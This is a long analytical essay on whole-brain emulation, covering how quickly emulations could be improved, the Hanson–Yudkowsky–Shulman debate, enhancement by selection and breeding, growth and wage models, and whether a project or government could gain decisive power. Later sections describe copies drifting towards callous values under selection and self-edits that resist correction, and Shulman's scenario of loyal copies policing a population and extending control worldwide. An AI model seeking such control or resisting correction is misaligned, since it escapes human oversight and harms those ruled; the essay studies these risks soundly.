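Some improvements are easy to check. If a new program produces the same neural activity as the old one with half as many chips, engineers can adopt it almost at once. They have to be more careful when they remove biological detail or change a learning rule, because any damage may take months of experience to appear. At five times human speed, an emulation takes about ten weeks to live through a year. Engineers can run 10,000 copies to test more cases, but they still have to wait ten weeks to see the effects of a year's experience.

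A project that tested each round of changes this way could complete five rounds a year. If each round doubled efficiency, it would rise 32-fold in a year, compared with nearly 500 million-fold for the same researchers without the wait. If each round raised efficiency by 20 per cent, it would rise 2.5-fold. Engineers could try many changes in parallel and combine the successful ones, but they would then have to test the combination.

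Large numbers of copies could shorten some tests. Suppose a flawed rule shifts an emulation's caution in one direction by the same amount each hour, making it unfit for work after 10,000 hours. Random hourly changes a hundred times as large would hide the shift in any single copy, but they would largely cancel out in the average of 10,000 copies. If the engineers could measure caution precisely enough, they could detect the shift after about ten hours. A test that short wouldn't reveal a fault that began only after months, such as one that appeared when old memories started to interfere with new ones.

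The project could also release improvements before the long tests finished and use them only for short tasks. An eight-hour run takes about an hour and a half at five times human speed, so spurs could become cheaper very quickly while long-running workers improved more slowly. The project would need long-running workers for its own research, and would have to decide how far to trust engineers running on an untested version of their own brains.

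Running emulations faster would relax this limit. At fifty times human speed, an emulation would experience a year in about a week. Researchers who reduced the computing each emulation needs could use some of the saving to run emulations faster, if communication between chips allowed it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a related problem in AI. Research requires both ideas and computing for experiments. If more of one is of little use without more of the other, self-improvement stalls once experiments use up the available computing. Attempts to measure how far one can replace the other have so far been inconclusive. Emulation research has an advantage because many of its experiments would consist of running emulations, so every gain in efficiency would reduce the computing needed for both the researchers and their test subjects.

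Biology would remain slow, however. To learn how living synapses change over a week, the engineers would have to watch living tissue for a week, which would feel like five weeks to a researcher running at five times human speed. Emulated scientists could plan better experiments and analyse the results faster, but someone would still have to care for the animals and operate the microscopes.

### Who would keep the gains?

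In the comments on Shulman's post, Hanson objected that the argument rested on "a basic economic confusion". A project that uses an emulation for its own research gives up what a customer would have paid for that emulation's time. Suppose the chips cost $20 an hour and customers pay $150. By Hanson's reasoning, in-house research costs the project $150 an hour, and a rival with enough money could buy research at the same price. Being good at making emulations would therefore earn the project profits, but give it no special advantage in making emulations cheaper.

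Yudkowsky replied that the project gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage would compound. Hanson answered that if buying from oneself were so valuable, firms would form huge cooperatives to do it. In practice, conglomerates often work better after they are broken up.

Hanson's reply works well once several firms can make emulations. Competition then pushes the price down towards the cost of the chips, and everyone can hire emulated researchers on similar terms. It works less well while one project has the only affordable design, because that project can't sell unlimited work at $150 an hour. Suppose it rents out 100,000 emulations at that price, and would have to lower the price to $138 to rent out another 10,000. Its revenue would rise from $15 million to $15.18 million an hour, or $18 for each additional emulation. Their chips cost $20 an hour each, so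 the project wouldn't rent them out. It could use them in its own laboratory for that $20, which is Yudkowsky's wholesale price. If chips were so scarce that the project had to withdraw emulations from better-paying customers, the cost of using them in the laboratory would rise towards Hanson's figure.

Hanson also said that anyone with wealth can invest in research. The economist James Miller agreed, saying that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed. But Shulman had the better argument on this point, because a rival without affordable emulations would have to spend the money on human experts. Even if the field had grown to several thousand people by then, no loan could quickly increase that number to 400,000. The leader could also refuse to rent out emulated engineers while still renting out emulated lawyers.

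His argument depends on secrecy, since the leader gets a far higher return on its research spending only while nobody else has an affordable design. Yudkowsky added that many software companies sell services while keeping their source code private. A leak of the kind Hanson expected would give rivals the leader's accumulated research. They would still need hardware, but the leader would no longer be the only one able to use it this way.

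Shulman thought that projects could often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. Whether that is long enough depends on the pace of improvement. Six months of secrecy covers 14 doublings if efficiency doubles every 13 days, but only two rounds of tests if the project has to wait ten weeks for each round.

A lead can also shrink without any further leaks. Suppose a rival obtains the original design six months after the leader started, and has as much hardware as the leader. If a is 0.5 and each side starts with 400,000 researchers, the leader's emulations are six times as efficient as the rival's when the rival starts. Six months later, the leader has reached 11 times the original efficiency and the rival six times. After another year, the leader has reached 21 times and the rival 16. If a were 1, the leader would keep the same relative advantage until it approached the ceiling,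 and if a were above 1, the gap would widen. Hanson's expectation of a close race is therefore most plausible if returns diminish quickly, or if the leader soon runs out of things to improve.

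## Could emulations be made much more capable than the people scanned?

Engineers could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without making it any cleverer. Copying the brain more accurately wouldn't help either, because even a perfect copy would only match the person scanned. For this reason the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) concluded in *The Singularity* that emulation alone would not produce minds above the human range, although it might help people find another method that would.

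### Choosing whom to copy

An employer can choose an exceptional person to emulate. In *Book Review*, a discussion of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016) imagines Google filling a thousand programming jobs with copies of one very smart and hard-working programmer. How much Google would gain depends on how widely people differ in these traits.

Suppose translators' speeds are normally distributed, with a mean of 500 words an hour and a standard deviation of 100. The table shows the likely speed of the fastest translator in a pool.

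| People in the pool | Lead of the best over the average | Words an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations | 751 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 824 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 986 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 1,140 |

Copying the best of a thousand translators raises output per worker by 65 per cent, and copying the best of a million nearly doubles it. The employer gets the whole gain as soon as the scan works. Selecting again from a million fresh copies of that translator would add nothing, because the copies would be identical. Any further gain from selection would require a wider pool, and searching everyone alive would add just 16 per cent to the speed of the best in a million.

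A bell curve understates how much output varies in some jobs, such as research, where a few people produce many times more than their colleagues. If each standard deviation doubled a person's output, the best of a thousand would produce about nine times as much as the median worker, and the best of a million nearly 30 times as much. Choosing the best people to scan would still provide this gain only once.

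Real projects would gain less than the table suggests. At $4 billion a scan, nobody would scan a million people to find the best, so the project would have to choose candidates by their test scores and career records. If scores have a correlation of r with true ability, the expected lead of the top scorer is only r times the figure in the table. The correlation for hiring tests is rarely above 0.5, which would cut the lead of the top scorer in a million to 2.4 standard deviations, or 743 words an hour. Most candidates would also refuse a fatal scan. If one in a thousand agreed, a pool of a million would shrink to a thousand. Firms that employ top professionals have also already picked them from a large pool, so a copy of the best candidate would improve on their present staff by less than the table's figure.

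### Training once for many copies

Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to figures in Sotala (2012), *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Copying a trained emulation avoids that expense and also justifies training that would be far too expensive for one person.

Suppose an emulation gets 10,000 hours of private tuition, and the emulation and its tutor each cost $200 an hour, for a total of $4 million. Spread over a human career of 60,000 hours, that would add about $67 to the cost of each hour's work. If 10,000 copies of the trained emulation each work for 1,000 hours, it would add 40 cents.

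An operator could also train a hundred copies in different ways, keep the most successful one, and repeat the process at the next stage of its career. This selection could work because different experiences make copies differ. But every copy would be learning with the same scanned brain, so the likely result is steady improvement, at about the pace people get better at their jobs.

Saved states would let employers keep workers at their best age. In figures Alexander quotes from Hanson's book, painters do their best work at about 46 to 52 if they develop it by experiment and at 24 to 34 if they start from a concept. According to the book, mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent a minute and recovers ten times as fast during rest, so someone who works for an hour needs a six-minute break. Replacing the tired worker with a rested copy saves those six minutes, a gain of 10 per cent. Shulman's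 guess that fresh copies might multiply output severalfold must rely on much larger differences between a person's good and bad hours.

### Thinking faster

Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, but it can have similar effects. A mind that runs just 10 per cent faster than its competitors gains over a month of thinking time each year, as Sotala points out. Even if communication between chips allowed much higher speeds, though, many jobs would benefit only up to a point. If a fraction f of a job is thinking and the rest is waiting for the outside world, an emulation running at n times human speed finishes the job faster by a factor of:

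1/((1 − f) + f/n)

A chemist who spends 20 per cent of her time waiting for reactions would finish her work 2.8 times as fast if she were emulated at five times human speed, and about five times as fast at a thousand times human speed.

Chalmers also quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' subjective time. Once the designers run on the computers they design, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if factories need a year to produce each new generation of chips, speed can't double more than once a year, however fast the designers think.

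### Altering the brain

The simplest alterations would imitate drugs. Alexander suggests applying a simulated stimulant to only a few brain regions, with no body to suffer side effects. Researchers could try it on thousands of copies and reload any that went wrong. If ten such changes could be combined, each raising output by 5 per cent, the total gain would be 63 per cent, about the same as the gain from copying the best of a thousand translators.

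Sotala considers larger changes, such as adding neurons. This might help, since brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. But the correlation is weak among humans, and people with large brains grew up with them. An adult emulation would have to learn to use its new neurons, which could take years. Sotala also discusses adding brain regions for special purposes, such as one that would let an emulation perceive computer code as directly as the visual cortex lets people perceive objects, but nobody knows how to design such a region.

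Direct links between minds might be easier, at least for copies. Hanson thinks emulations could read each other's surface thoughts by putting matching brain areas into matching states. This would most likely work between recent copies of one person, since their neurons still correspond. Sotala imagines minds passing whole skills to one another, which would work only if a skill were a separable part of the brain.

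Optimists about these changes argue mainly that emulations are easy to experiment on. Unlike a surgeon, an operator can undo a change completely by restoring a saved copy of the emulation. Sotala describes a mind making thousands or millions of copies of itself, each with a different change, and deleting those that don't improve. He accepts that some changes could cause problems that appear only later, and proposes long, intensive tests to find them.

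There would be plenty of money for such research. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply to the review, *Alexander on Age of Em*, suggested that researchers who made an emulation 10 per cent cheaper to run could charge its copies 5 per cent of their wages. Researchers who made an emulation better at its work could charge in the same way. If 400,000 emulations earned $200 an hour around the clock, 5 per cent of their wages would come to $35 billion a year.

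But it is hard to change one thing in a brain without changing others. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) notes in *Everything and More* that the chemicals that regulate neurons in the worm *C. elegans* act on every neuron and synapse. They can switch a whole circuit on or off without changing its wiring. An engineer who adjusts one chemical to improve an emulation's attention may therefore alter its mood or judgement as well. Confining the change to one region helps less if that region does several jobs.

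Some apparent faults are also useful. Alexander expects employers to suppress daydreaming and sexual desire, and perhaps to control their workers' reward centres, until emulations want only to do the task in front of them. Hanson replied that breaks improve even motivated people's work, that people notice hidden problems when their minds wander, and that workers who focus only on immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships. He expects engineers to repair and reuse the parts of the mind they inherit.

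### Why Hanson expects redesign to come late

Hanson allows for a limited set of tweaks early on, but not for a general reorganisation of the mind. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), an email exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as machine code, without the readable code its programmers wrote. Someone with dozens of these programs would struggle to work out a general design from them. Programmers find it hard to rejuvenate old software even when they can read it.

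Smigrodzki thought the comparison was misleading, because a brain organises itself from a few principles and stores most of its detail as memories. He also thought brains were modular, since a brain-machine interface with a few hundred electrodes can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. Hanson answered that one such case doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software. He added that statistical programs also learn from data, and that their machine code is no easier to understand.

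Smigrodzki is probably right that the principles take up much less space than the memories. The human genome would fit in a gigabyte, while a record of the synapses would take petabytes. But short instructions can be hard to change safely. To test a new principle of brain development, researchers would have to raise a mind from infancy, and a 20-year childhood would take four years at five times human speed. This supports Hanson's view that redesign would come well after the first tweaks.

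### Breeding from altered copies

Trial and error might produce large gains before anyone understands the brain well enough to redesign it. An operator would make random changes to many copies of an emulation, test them, keep the best one and repeat with copies of it. Each round creates new differences, so the gains can build up beyond what choosing among existing people can achieve.

Suppose random changes slow a translator by 20 words an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 10 words. About 98 per cent of the altered copies would be worse than the original, but the best of a thousand would be 12 words an hour faster than the original. A test that lasts three months for the emulation takes 18 days at five times human speed, so the operator can complete 20 rounds a year. At $200 for each hour a copy experiences, a round costs about $440 million. An operator who started with the best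 of a thousand translators would have an emulation that translates faster than anyone alive within 16 months, provided that good changes remained as easy to find.

The result depends heavily on how accurate and how quick the test is. If test scores correlated at only 0.5 with true speed, the top scorer would be about four words an hour slower than the original. An operator who retested the winner would notice this, but the search would stall. Translation speed is easy to measure, but it can take years to find out whether someone is a great scientist. With a two-year test, the operator could complete only five rounds in two years.

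Diminishing returns could also end the process. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, so that the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. If every generation instead gained 10 per cent, intelligence on the same scale would double about every seven generations.

Breeding could change an emulation's values as well. Suppose each round shifts some trait that the test doesn't measure, such as concern for other people, by 0.3 standard deviations, as measured among humans. If the shifts are in random directions, they add up to about 1.3 standard deviations after 20 rounds. If callous copies score slightly better, the shifts all go the same way and add up to six, roughly as far from average as the most extreme person in a billion. Deliberate editing could also change values. In Sotala's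 example, an emulation relieves its grief by making itself believe its dead friends are alive, and then no longer wants to correct the mistake.

Longer rounds would give the improved copies time to find safer methods, and an operator could stop once the copies were clever enough to help with that research. Both precautions take time, so a rival who skipped them would move ahead. The people involved might not be cautious, since anyone who volunteers for a fatal scan and then agrees to the creation of thousands of damaged copies probably has an unusual tolerance for risk.

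### Gradual gains and a possible leap

Scanning more capable people would give emulations a large early advantage, which would then level off. Training and drug-like adjustments would probably add to it gradually. A leap far beyond human ability would need changes that make further changes easier to find, through either breeding or a real understanding of how brains work. Neither is likely to begin with the first emulations, which might not stay reliable long enough to test such changes.

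A redesign that comes late for the emulations might still come soon for biological humans. Hanson's main scenario, as Alexander describes it, lasts thousands of years for the emulations but only a year or two for biological humans. If redesign took a thousand years of work by emulations, biological humans would wait one year for it if the emulations ran a thousand times as fast as humans, and two centuries if they ran five times as fast.

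## How fast would emulations change the wider economy?

Emulations wouldn't have to be smarter than people to change the economy, because factories could make more of them. Hanson has based his forecasts on this since 1994. He later put the argument into equations, which give much slower growth than the monthly doubling of the economy he settled on in *The Age of Em*.

### Machines that help and machines that replace

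Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard model in which output, Y, depends on technology and three inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If β is 0.5, doubling K alone multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Ordinary computers complement human labour in the sense that adding more of them makes each worker's time more valuable, because the inputs are multiplied together.

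Hanson then divides labour into L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can replace them, such as emulations. Because the two are added, an extra emulated accountant affects the labour market just as an extra human accountant would, by adding to the supply of accounting labour and lowering what employers will pay for it.

While emulations are too expensive to use, wages rise with output per person. Once emulations are worth buying, investors buy either them or ordinary computers, whichever earns more, so wages must fall with the price of computers. Hanson assumes that this price halves every two years. At that rate, a job that paid $200 an hour when emulations first competed for it would pay about $6 ten years later.

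The model's steady growth rate, g, is:

Before emulations: g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

After emulations: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Here, a is the growth rate of technology, h is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing at 1 per cent a year and population at 1.5 per cent. Output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before emulations, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 per cent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months.

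Growth accelerates partly because the number of workers no longer depends on the birth rate. It also accelerates because extra output can now buy workers as well as machines, and both produce more output. Hanson doesn't think the high speed of emulations adds much to growth, because one fast emulation costs about as much as several slow ones.

The result depends heavily on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling when emulations arrived, the formula would give a growth rate of 0.01/0.23, or 4.3 per cent, the same as before. If the price halved every five years, output would double about every three years and four months. Hanson chose exponents that add up to less than 1, so doubling every input produces less than twice the output. When he raised them all by a fifth, the doubling time fell below six months. If they added up to 1, the economy could grow as fast as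 it could copy its workers and machines, even without technical progress.

In another version, technology improves with experience. Machines then need to take over less than 4 per cent of labour's contribution to cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. If they take over slightly more, growth accelerates without limit. Computers have taken over plenty of human work since Hanson wrote the paper, but growth has not sped up like this, so that version is hard to believe.

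### How quickly machines would take over jobs

In the simple model, machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson also tried a version that ranks jobs by how much better people are than computers at doing them. Computers first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. People keep the rest, and their wages can rise for a long time as computers make those jobs more valuable.

In his example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in a job a quarter of the way up. Computers could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years. But this assumes output per person grows by 22 per cent a year. With growth of 2 per cent, the same change takes six years, or about 14 if computer prices also halve only every five years.

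The simple model fits emulated desk workers better than it fits most software. A program may be far better than people at arithmetic and very poor at negotiation, but an emulation should be about as good as the scanned person at both. Emulations could therefore start doing desk jobs with similar pay at about the same time. The ranked version would fit physical jobs better, because those also depend on the price of robot bodies. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

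### How low wages would go

As in Hanson's example of the copied lawyer, wages in a trade would fall towards the lowest wage any capable emulation would accept. Hanson later estimated that almost all wages would be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. He thought this would require scanning about 1,000 people and finding about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. If an emulation's hardware and utilities cost $2 an hour, it might earn up to about $8.

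Extra pay for talent would mostly disappear too, because a brilliant emulation costs no more to copy than a mediocre one. Firms that now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more. Economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, praised this analysis in a 2016 Econlib post. He thought Malthus's theory that population growth pushes wages down to subsistence had failed colossally for biological humans but would finally work for minds that employers can copy.

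Wages could stay higher where there was little competition. In the 1994 essay, a family of copies might agree to limit its numbers, as a software company might keep its prices well above the cost of making another copy. If all the good emulated surgeons came from one person, they could keep their fees high until somebody scanned or trained a rival.

Biological humans would then need income from something other than work. If a person's savings grew with output at 45 per cent a year, they would be worth nearly ten times as much after five years, but someone with no savings would gain nothing. Hanson suggested letting people sell shares of their future wages before those wages fell and invest the money in a mix of other assets. If politicians had to protect the losers, he preferred taxing emulations to banning them, because a ban would only move the work to another country.

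Some customers might also insist on being served by humans. If people therefore kept a fifth of labour's former share of output, Hanson's doubling time would lengthen from 18 to 27 months, and human wages would again rise with the economy.

### Whether emulations would be paid

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan (2016) expected owners to copy the most docile people they could find and treat the copies as slaves. He argued that threats would work well because the emulations couldn't quit, and pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who produced a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives.

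In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) replied that pain seems to motivate people only in routine physical work, and that the most productive people today work for other reasons. He also argued that when wages are close to the cost of hardware, an owner gains little by not paying wages. This would be true in a mature market, but an early emulation might cost $20 an hour to run and do work worth $200. Its owner could gain up to $180 an hour by not paying it, so slavery would be most profitable at the beginning.

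Hanson challenged Caplan to check random pages of the book. Caplan checked five in *Hanson's Predictions* and judged 80 per cent of the claims wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson tallied Caplan's verdicts and got 63 per cent wrong, or 31 per cent without the disputes over whether emulations would behave like robots. Whether emulations would be docile has little effect on the growth forecast, since an unpaid emulation adds as much to output as a paid one. It has more effect on who receives the income. Caplan expected biological humans to own everything, while Hanson expected their share to fall slowly.

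Scott Alexander accepted most of Hanson's economics but asked what the growth would be for. In his *Book Review*, he imagined companies run by algorithms selling batteries and trucks to one another after every human customer had gone, so that output kept rising but nobody benefited. He saw emulations altered to care only about work as a step towards such an economy. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who writes long essays in his spare time, was the kind of hard worker he had in mind.

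That is a fair defence of people who work hard, but it doesn't answer Alexander's point about output. In Hanson's own model, ten years of growth at 45 per cent multiplies total output by 90, which economists would record as a boom if they measured nothing else. But the number of emulations grows nearly 2,900-fold in the same period, so output per worker falls by about 97 per cent.

### From 18 months to one month

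*The Age of Em* bases its one-month doubling time on factories and history. According to passages Alexander quotes, machine shops and factories can make machines equivalent to their own in about one to three months. Caplan quotes an example about 3D printers that can print half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks.

But a machine shop buys its steel, motors and electronics from other firms. To double, the whole economy would also have to copy the mines, power stations and roads that supply the shop. The world's buildings, equipment and infrastructure are worth very roughly three years of output. If everyone stopped consuming and all output went into copying them, doubling would take about two years. Running every factory around the clock, instead of 40 hours a week, might reduce this to six months.

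To double every month, the economy would have to produce goods each year worth about eight times its capital, instead of about a third of its capital. That is a 25-fold increase. Working around the clock would raise output about fourfold. Some of the remaining increase could come from cheaper, less durable buildings, which Hanson expects in a fast-growing economy, and some from better technology. His estimate is physically possible, but a machine shop is weak evidence for it.

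His historical argument in *Caplan Debate Status* is that the growth rate jumped more than fiftyfold with the arrival of farming and again with the arrival of industry, and that each jump took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month.

Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a forecast, especially one about timing. Hanson's growth paper cites a projection he made in 1998 from the same history. Its median forecast was for the economy to start doubling every one or two years around 2025, but world output still grows by about 3 per cent a year. Hanson attached large uncertainties to that date, so missing it doesn't refute his idea, but it doesn't support a more precise forecast either.

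### How soon an emulation would pay for itself

Chip prices also give an estimate of how quickly an emulation could pay for its hardware. An H100 costs $25,000 to buy and rents for $2 an hour, so renting it out recovers the purchase price after 12,500 hours, or about 17 months of continuous use. An emulation that breaks even with a $200-an-hour professional uses 100 of these chips. They cost $2.5 million to buy, which the emulation's earnings would also cover in about 17 months. Electricity, buildings and idle time would lengthen the payback period.

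If the owners spend all of an emulation's earnings on more chips, and each chip takes time T to pay for itself, the number of emulations doubles in about 0.69 × T. The table assumes the work always sells for $200 an hour.

| Hardware cost per hour of work | Chips per emulation | Price of chips | Payback time | Doubling time with all earnings reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 100 | $2.5 million | 17 months | 12 months |
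| $20 | 10 | $250,000 | 52 days | 36 days |
| $2 | 1 | $25,000 | 5 days | under 4 days |

If an emulation cost a tenth of the human wage, the number of emulations could double about as fast as Hanson expects the whole economy to double. At break-even, where an emulation costs as much as the human wage, doubling would take a year, even with no overheads.

The shorter payback times wouldn't last, because emulations' pay would fall from $200 an hour towards the cost of their hardware as more of them competed for work. If pay fell to four times that cost, the upper end of Hanson's range, payback would take a little over four months and the number of emulations would double every three months. If pay fell all the way to the cost of hardware, payback would again take 17 months, however little computing an emulation needed.

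Cheaper chips could shorten it again. Emulated engineers might design better chips, and competition might reduce chip companies' profits. But rents would probably fall too, so prices would then be a poor guide to growth. The pace would depend on how quickly emulations, chip factories and power stations could together build a second set of all three.

### When one slow input holds back the rest

Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. He expected zoning laws, other regulations and shortages of natural resources and suitable land to slow growth. Any crucial task that emulations did badly would also slow it, because biological humans would have to do that task at their usual speed.

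Part of this disagreement is about how easily one input can replace another. Suppose desk work accounts for a quarter of the value of output and emulations increase the supply of it a thousandfold. In an equation like Hanson's, with an exponent of 0.25, output rises 5.6-fold even if nothing else changes. But if other inputs can't easily replace each other, the result might look like this, where x is the increase in desk work:

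Y = 1 / (0.25/x + 0.75)

A thousandfold increase now raises output by only a third, and even an infinite increase would raise it by about the same amount. A firm with a thousand architects still can't build more houses than its bricklayers have time for. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution. It is 1 in Hanson's equation and 0.5 in this one. If emulations with robot bodies could do all human work, which earns about half of world output, output could double under this second equation but grow no further.

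Both calculations hold the other inputs fixed, so they underestimate growth over several years. Emulations could plan mines, design machines to lay bricks and find substitutes for scarce materials. Growth would then depend on whichever input remained hardest to increase. The whole economy could go through the kind of "growth spurt" that Cunningham and colleagues describe in software, growing rapidly and then slowing when another input runs short.

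Electricity might be one of the first limits. Forty million H100s at full power use 28 gigawatts, while the world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average. If the number of chips doubled every month, they would need all the world's electricity after seven months. Making chips ten times as efficient would postpone this by only about three months. A reader commenting on *Caplan on Age of Em* calculated that industry doubling every month could surround the sun with solar cells in about two years. Even if that were possible, the power stations for the first few doublings would have to be on Earth, on land that people already own.

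Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have implied that farming and industry would never speed up growth. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. A city or nation that removed the obstacles to an emulation economy might quickly dominate the world, so there would be a strong incentive to remove them. Caplan answered that monthly doubling would require overcoming an "accelerating series of bottlenecks", because each doubling would create new ones. He put the odds of monthly doubling at no better than one in a million, even if emulations arrived, and predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

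Caplan seems overconfident. Industry raised growth rates far more than twofold, and China's economy doubled about every eight years for three decades with ordinary human workers. But Hanson conceded in his reply that his book is mainly about what happens after people have overcome the obstacles. If overcoming them takes 15 years, the first generation of emulations will enter the economy gradually, even if very fast growth follows.

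### Slow customers

Many jobs need a body or a person the client already trusts. Hanson guessed that about 80 per cent of emulations would do office work and 20 per cent physical work. Physical work makes up a much larger share today, when many of the world's workers farm, build, cook or look after people. Until robots could do these jobs cheaply, emulations would mostly compete for office jobs, where their pay would fall fastest.

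Hanson thought in 1994 that the labour market would take time to absorb emulations, even in offices. An emulation could read manuals at high speed, but people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues. At first, nearly all those colleagues would be biological humans, so extra speed might not be worth its cost. Once many emulations worked together, whole teams could run faster. Until reliability improved, resets would also prevent emulations from learning a job from colleagues. In many countries, the law would have to change before an emulation could sign off a building's plans or prescribe a drug.

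Hanson expected market acceptance to take months or years, and Shulman's answer was to sell the emulations' work anonymously online. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he suggested that the project buy an existing company as cover and sell the work through its website. The income would pay for the emulations' computing, and anything left over would fund research to make them cheaper. The project could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives in secret. To prove that it had succeeded, it could have an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human write a complex original text immediately after a request. This would no longer be proof, because language models can do it too.

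Secret online sales could speed things up if emulations were already very cheap when they arrived, but would do little for a project that had only just reached break-even. At break-even, 10,000 emulations running around the clock would cost $17.5 billion a year. To cover this, the company would need several per cent of all spending on music, books and games, and income on that scale would be hard to hide. At $2 an hour each, they would cost $175 million a year, which an ordinary successful publisher might earn.

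### The time it might take

Even if customers were willing, the supply of chips would still limit how quickly emulations could spread. In the *AI 2027* projection, the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every ten months. Chip production would be hard to expand much faster at first, because a new chip factory usually takes several years to build. If emulation owners tried to reinvest all their earnings in chips, they would mostly bid up the price.

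If an emulation cost as much as a human worker, the chips of 2026 could support enough emulations to do the work of about two million full-time employees. Matching the human workforce of 3.6 billion would take nearly 11 more doublings of that capacity, or about nine years at ten months each. It would take about six years if emulations cost a tenth of the human wage when they arrived, and between three and four if they cost a hundredth. These times would be shorter if each emulation came to need less computing, and longer if there were shortages of electricity or customers.

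These times are much longer than a month but would still be very short for people who had trained for the jobs that disappeared. They also roughly fit a later forecast by Hanson, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes. In that forecast, the change takes about ten years, and only afterwards might world output double within months or less.

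## Would early emulations, or their owners, gain decisive power over other people?

Emulations could change who holds power long before they do most of the world's work. One group might gain a decisive advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. That group could be the project that made the first cheap emulations, a government that took over the project, or the emulations themselves.

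A company would find it hardest to gain decisive power, because it would depend on a state that could seize it. It would need courts to enforce its contracts for chips and electricity, and police to keep thieves out. In the 2008 exchange in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman pointed out that a project could promise its lenders absurdly high interest, but if it became powerful enough, no court could make it pay, so the lenders would have to rely on its honour. He also thought profit was a weak motive for releasing emulations that might soon upset the economy in which the owners hoped to spend their money. A chief executive might do better to emulate close friends and relatives, test their loyalty and run the copies as a cartel.

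### If a government took over

Shulman thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles than knowingly leave emulation to an uncontrolled private firm. In his scenario, a country with much of the world's computing hardware runs a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. It scans only people with the right skills and proven loyalty, tests some copies to destruction, and regularly restores the others from earlier saved states. The copies operate military robots and watch the population, so the government no longer fears rebellion. Nuclear weapons deter foreign attack, as they do now. The emulations improve themselves, build new factories and eventually extend their control to the rest of the planet.

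With the hardware of 2026, this would go much more slowly than Shulman imagined. At break-even, a country with a quarter of the world's AI chips would gain the equivalent of fewer than half a million workers, while the United States has over a million people on active military duty. The extra workers could staff a formidable weapons laboratory, but they couldn't occupy a rival country. For that, the government would need much cheaper emulations, a great many robots and a way to disarm its rivals without provoking a nuclear war. A rival that expected to be disarmed might attack first, even if the programme was failing.

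A government would need much less to dominate its own citizens. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and copies of a few tested loyalists could weaken that check. Hanson agreed that "an economically powerful Stalin" could run such a project and said everyone should agree to avoid it. Shulman replied that social democrats or libertarians might do the same if they expected someone worse to do it otherwise. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would end up ruling the world. Hanson gave no number and said Shulman had yet to explain how such a regime would arise. Shulman said he had a detailed model but would need several posts to set it out.

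### Whether there is a race to win

Hanson's main objection was that emulation is no more winner-take-all than other technologies that cut costs. Firms and countries would adopt emulations because they were profitable, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only for war. He parodied Shulman's position as a speech by someone so sure the enemy plans annihilation that any cooperation looks like surrender. He said that people who expect a war and prepare for it often end up in one.

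The economist James Miller sided with Shulman. He argued that war is rare today mostly because people don't gain from it, and that they fight when they do. He feared that the American and Chinese militaries would both prefer to go slowly but that each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. He hoped the United States would have such a large lead that China wouldn't try to win, but he doubted it would, given China's growth.

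Their disagreement depends largely on how bad it is to come second. Suppose a country scores 100 for winning and 0 for a disaster, which would ruin both countries. If both are cautious, each has an even chance of winning, with a 2 per cent risk of disaster. If only one rushes, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent and the risk of disaster to 10 per cent. If both rush, their chances are even, but the risk of disaster is 18 per cent. The table gives a country's average score.

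| What the countries do | If losing is worth 20 | If losing is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 59 | 88 |
| Only this country rushes | 76 | 86 |
| Only its rival rushes | 32 | 76 |
| Both rush | 49 | 74 |

In Miller's dilemma, losing the race is worth 20, so a country does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, and both end up worse off than if they had been cautious. Caution is better either way when losing is worth 80. If governments believed Hanson's prediction that the losers would keep trading and getting richer, they would have little reason to race.

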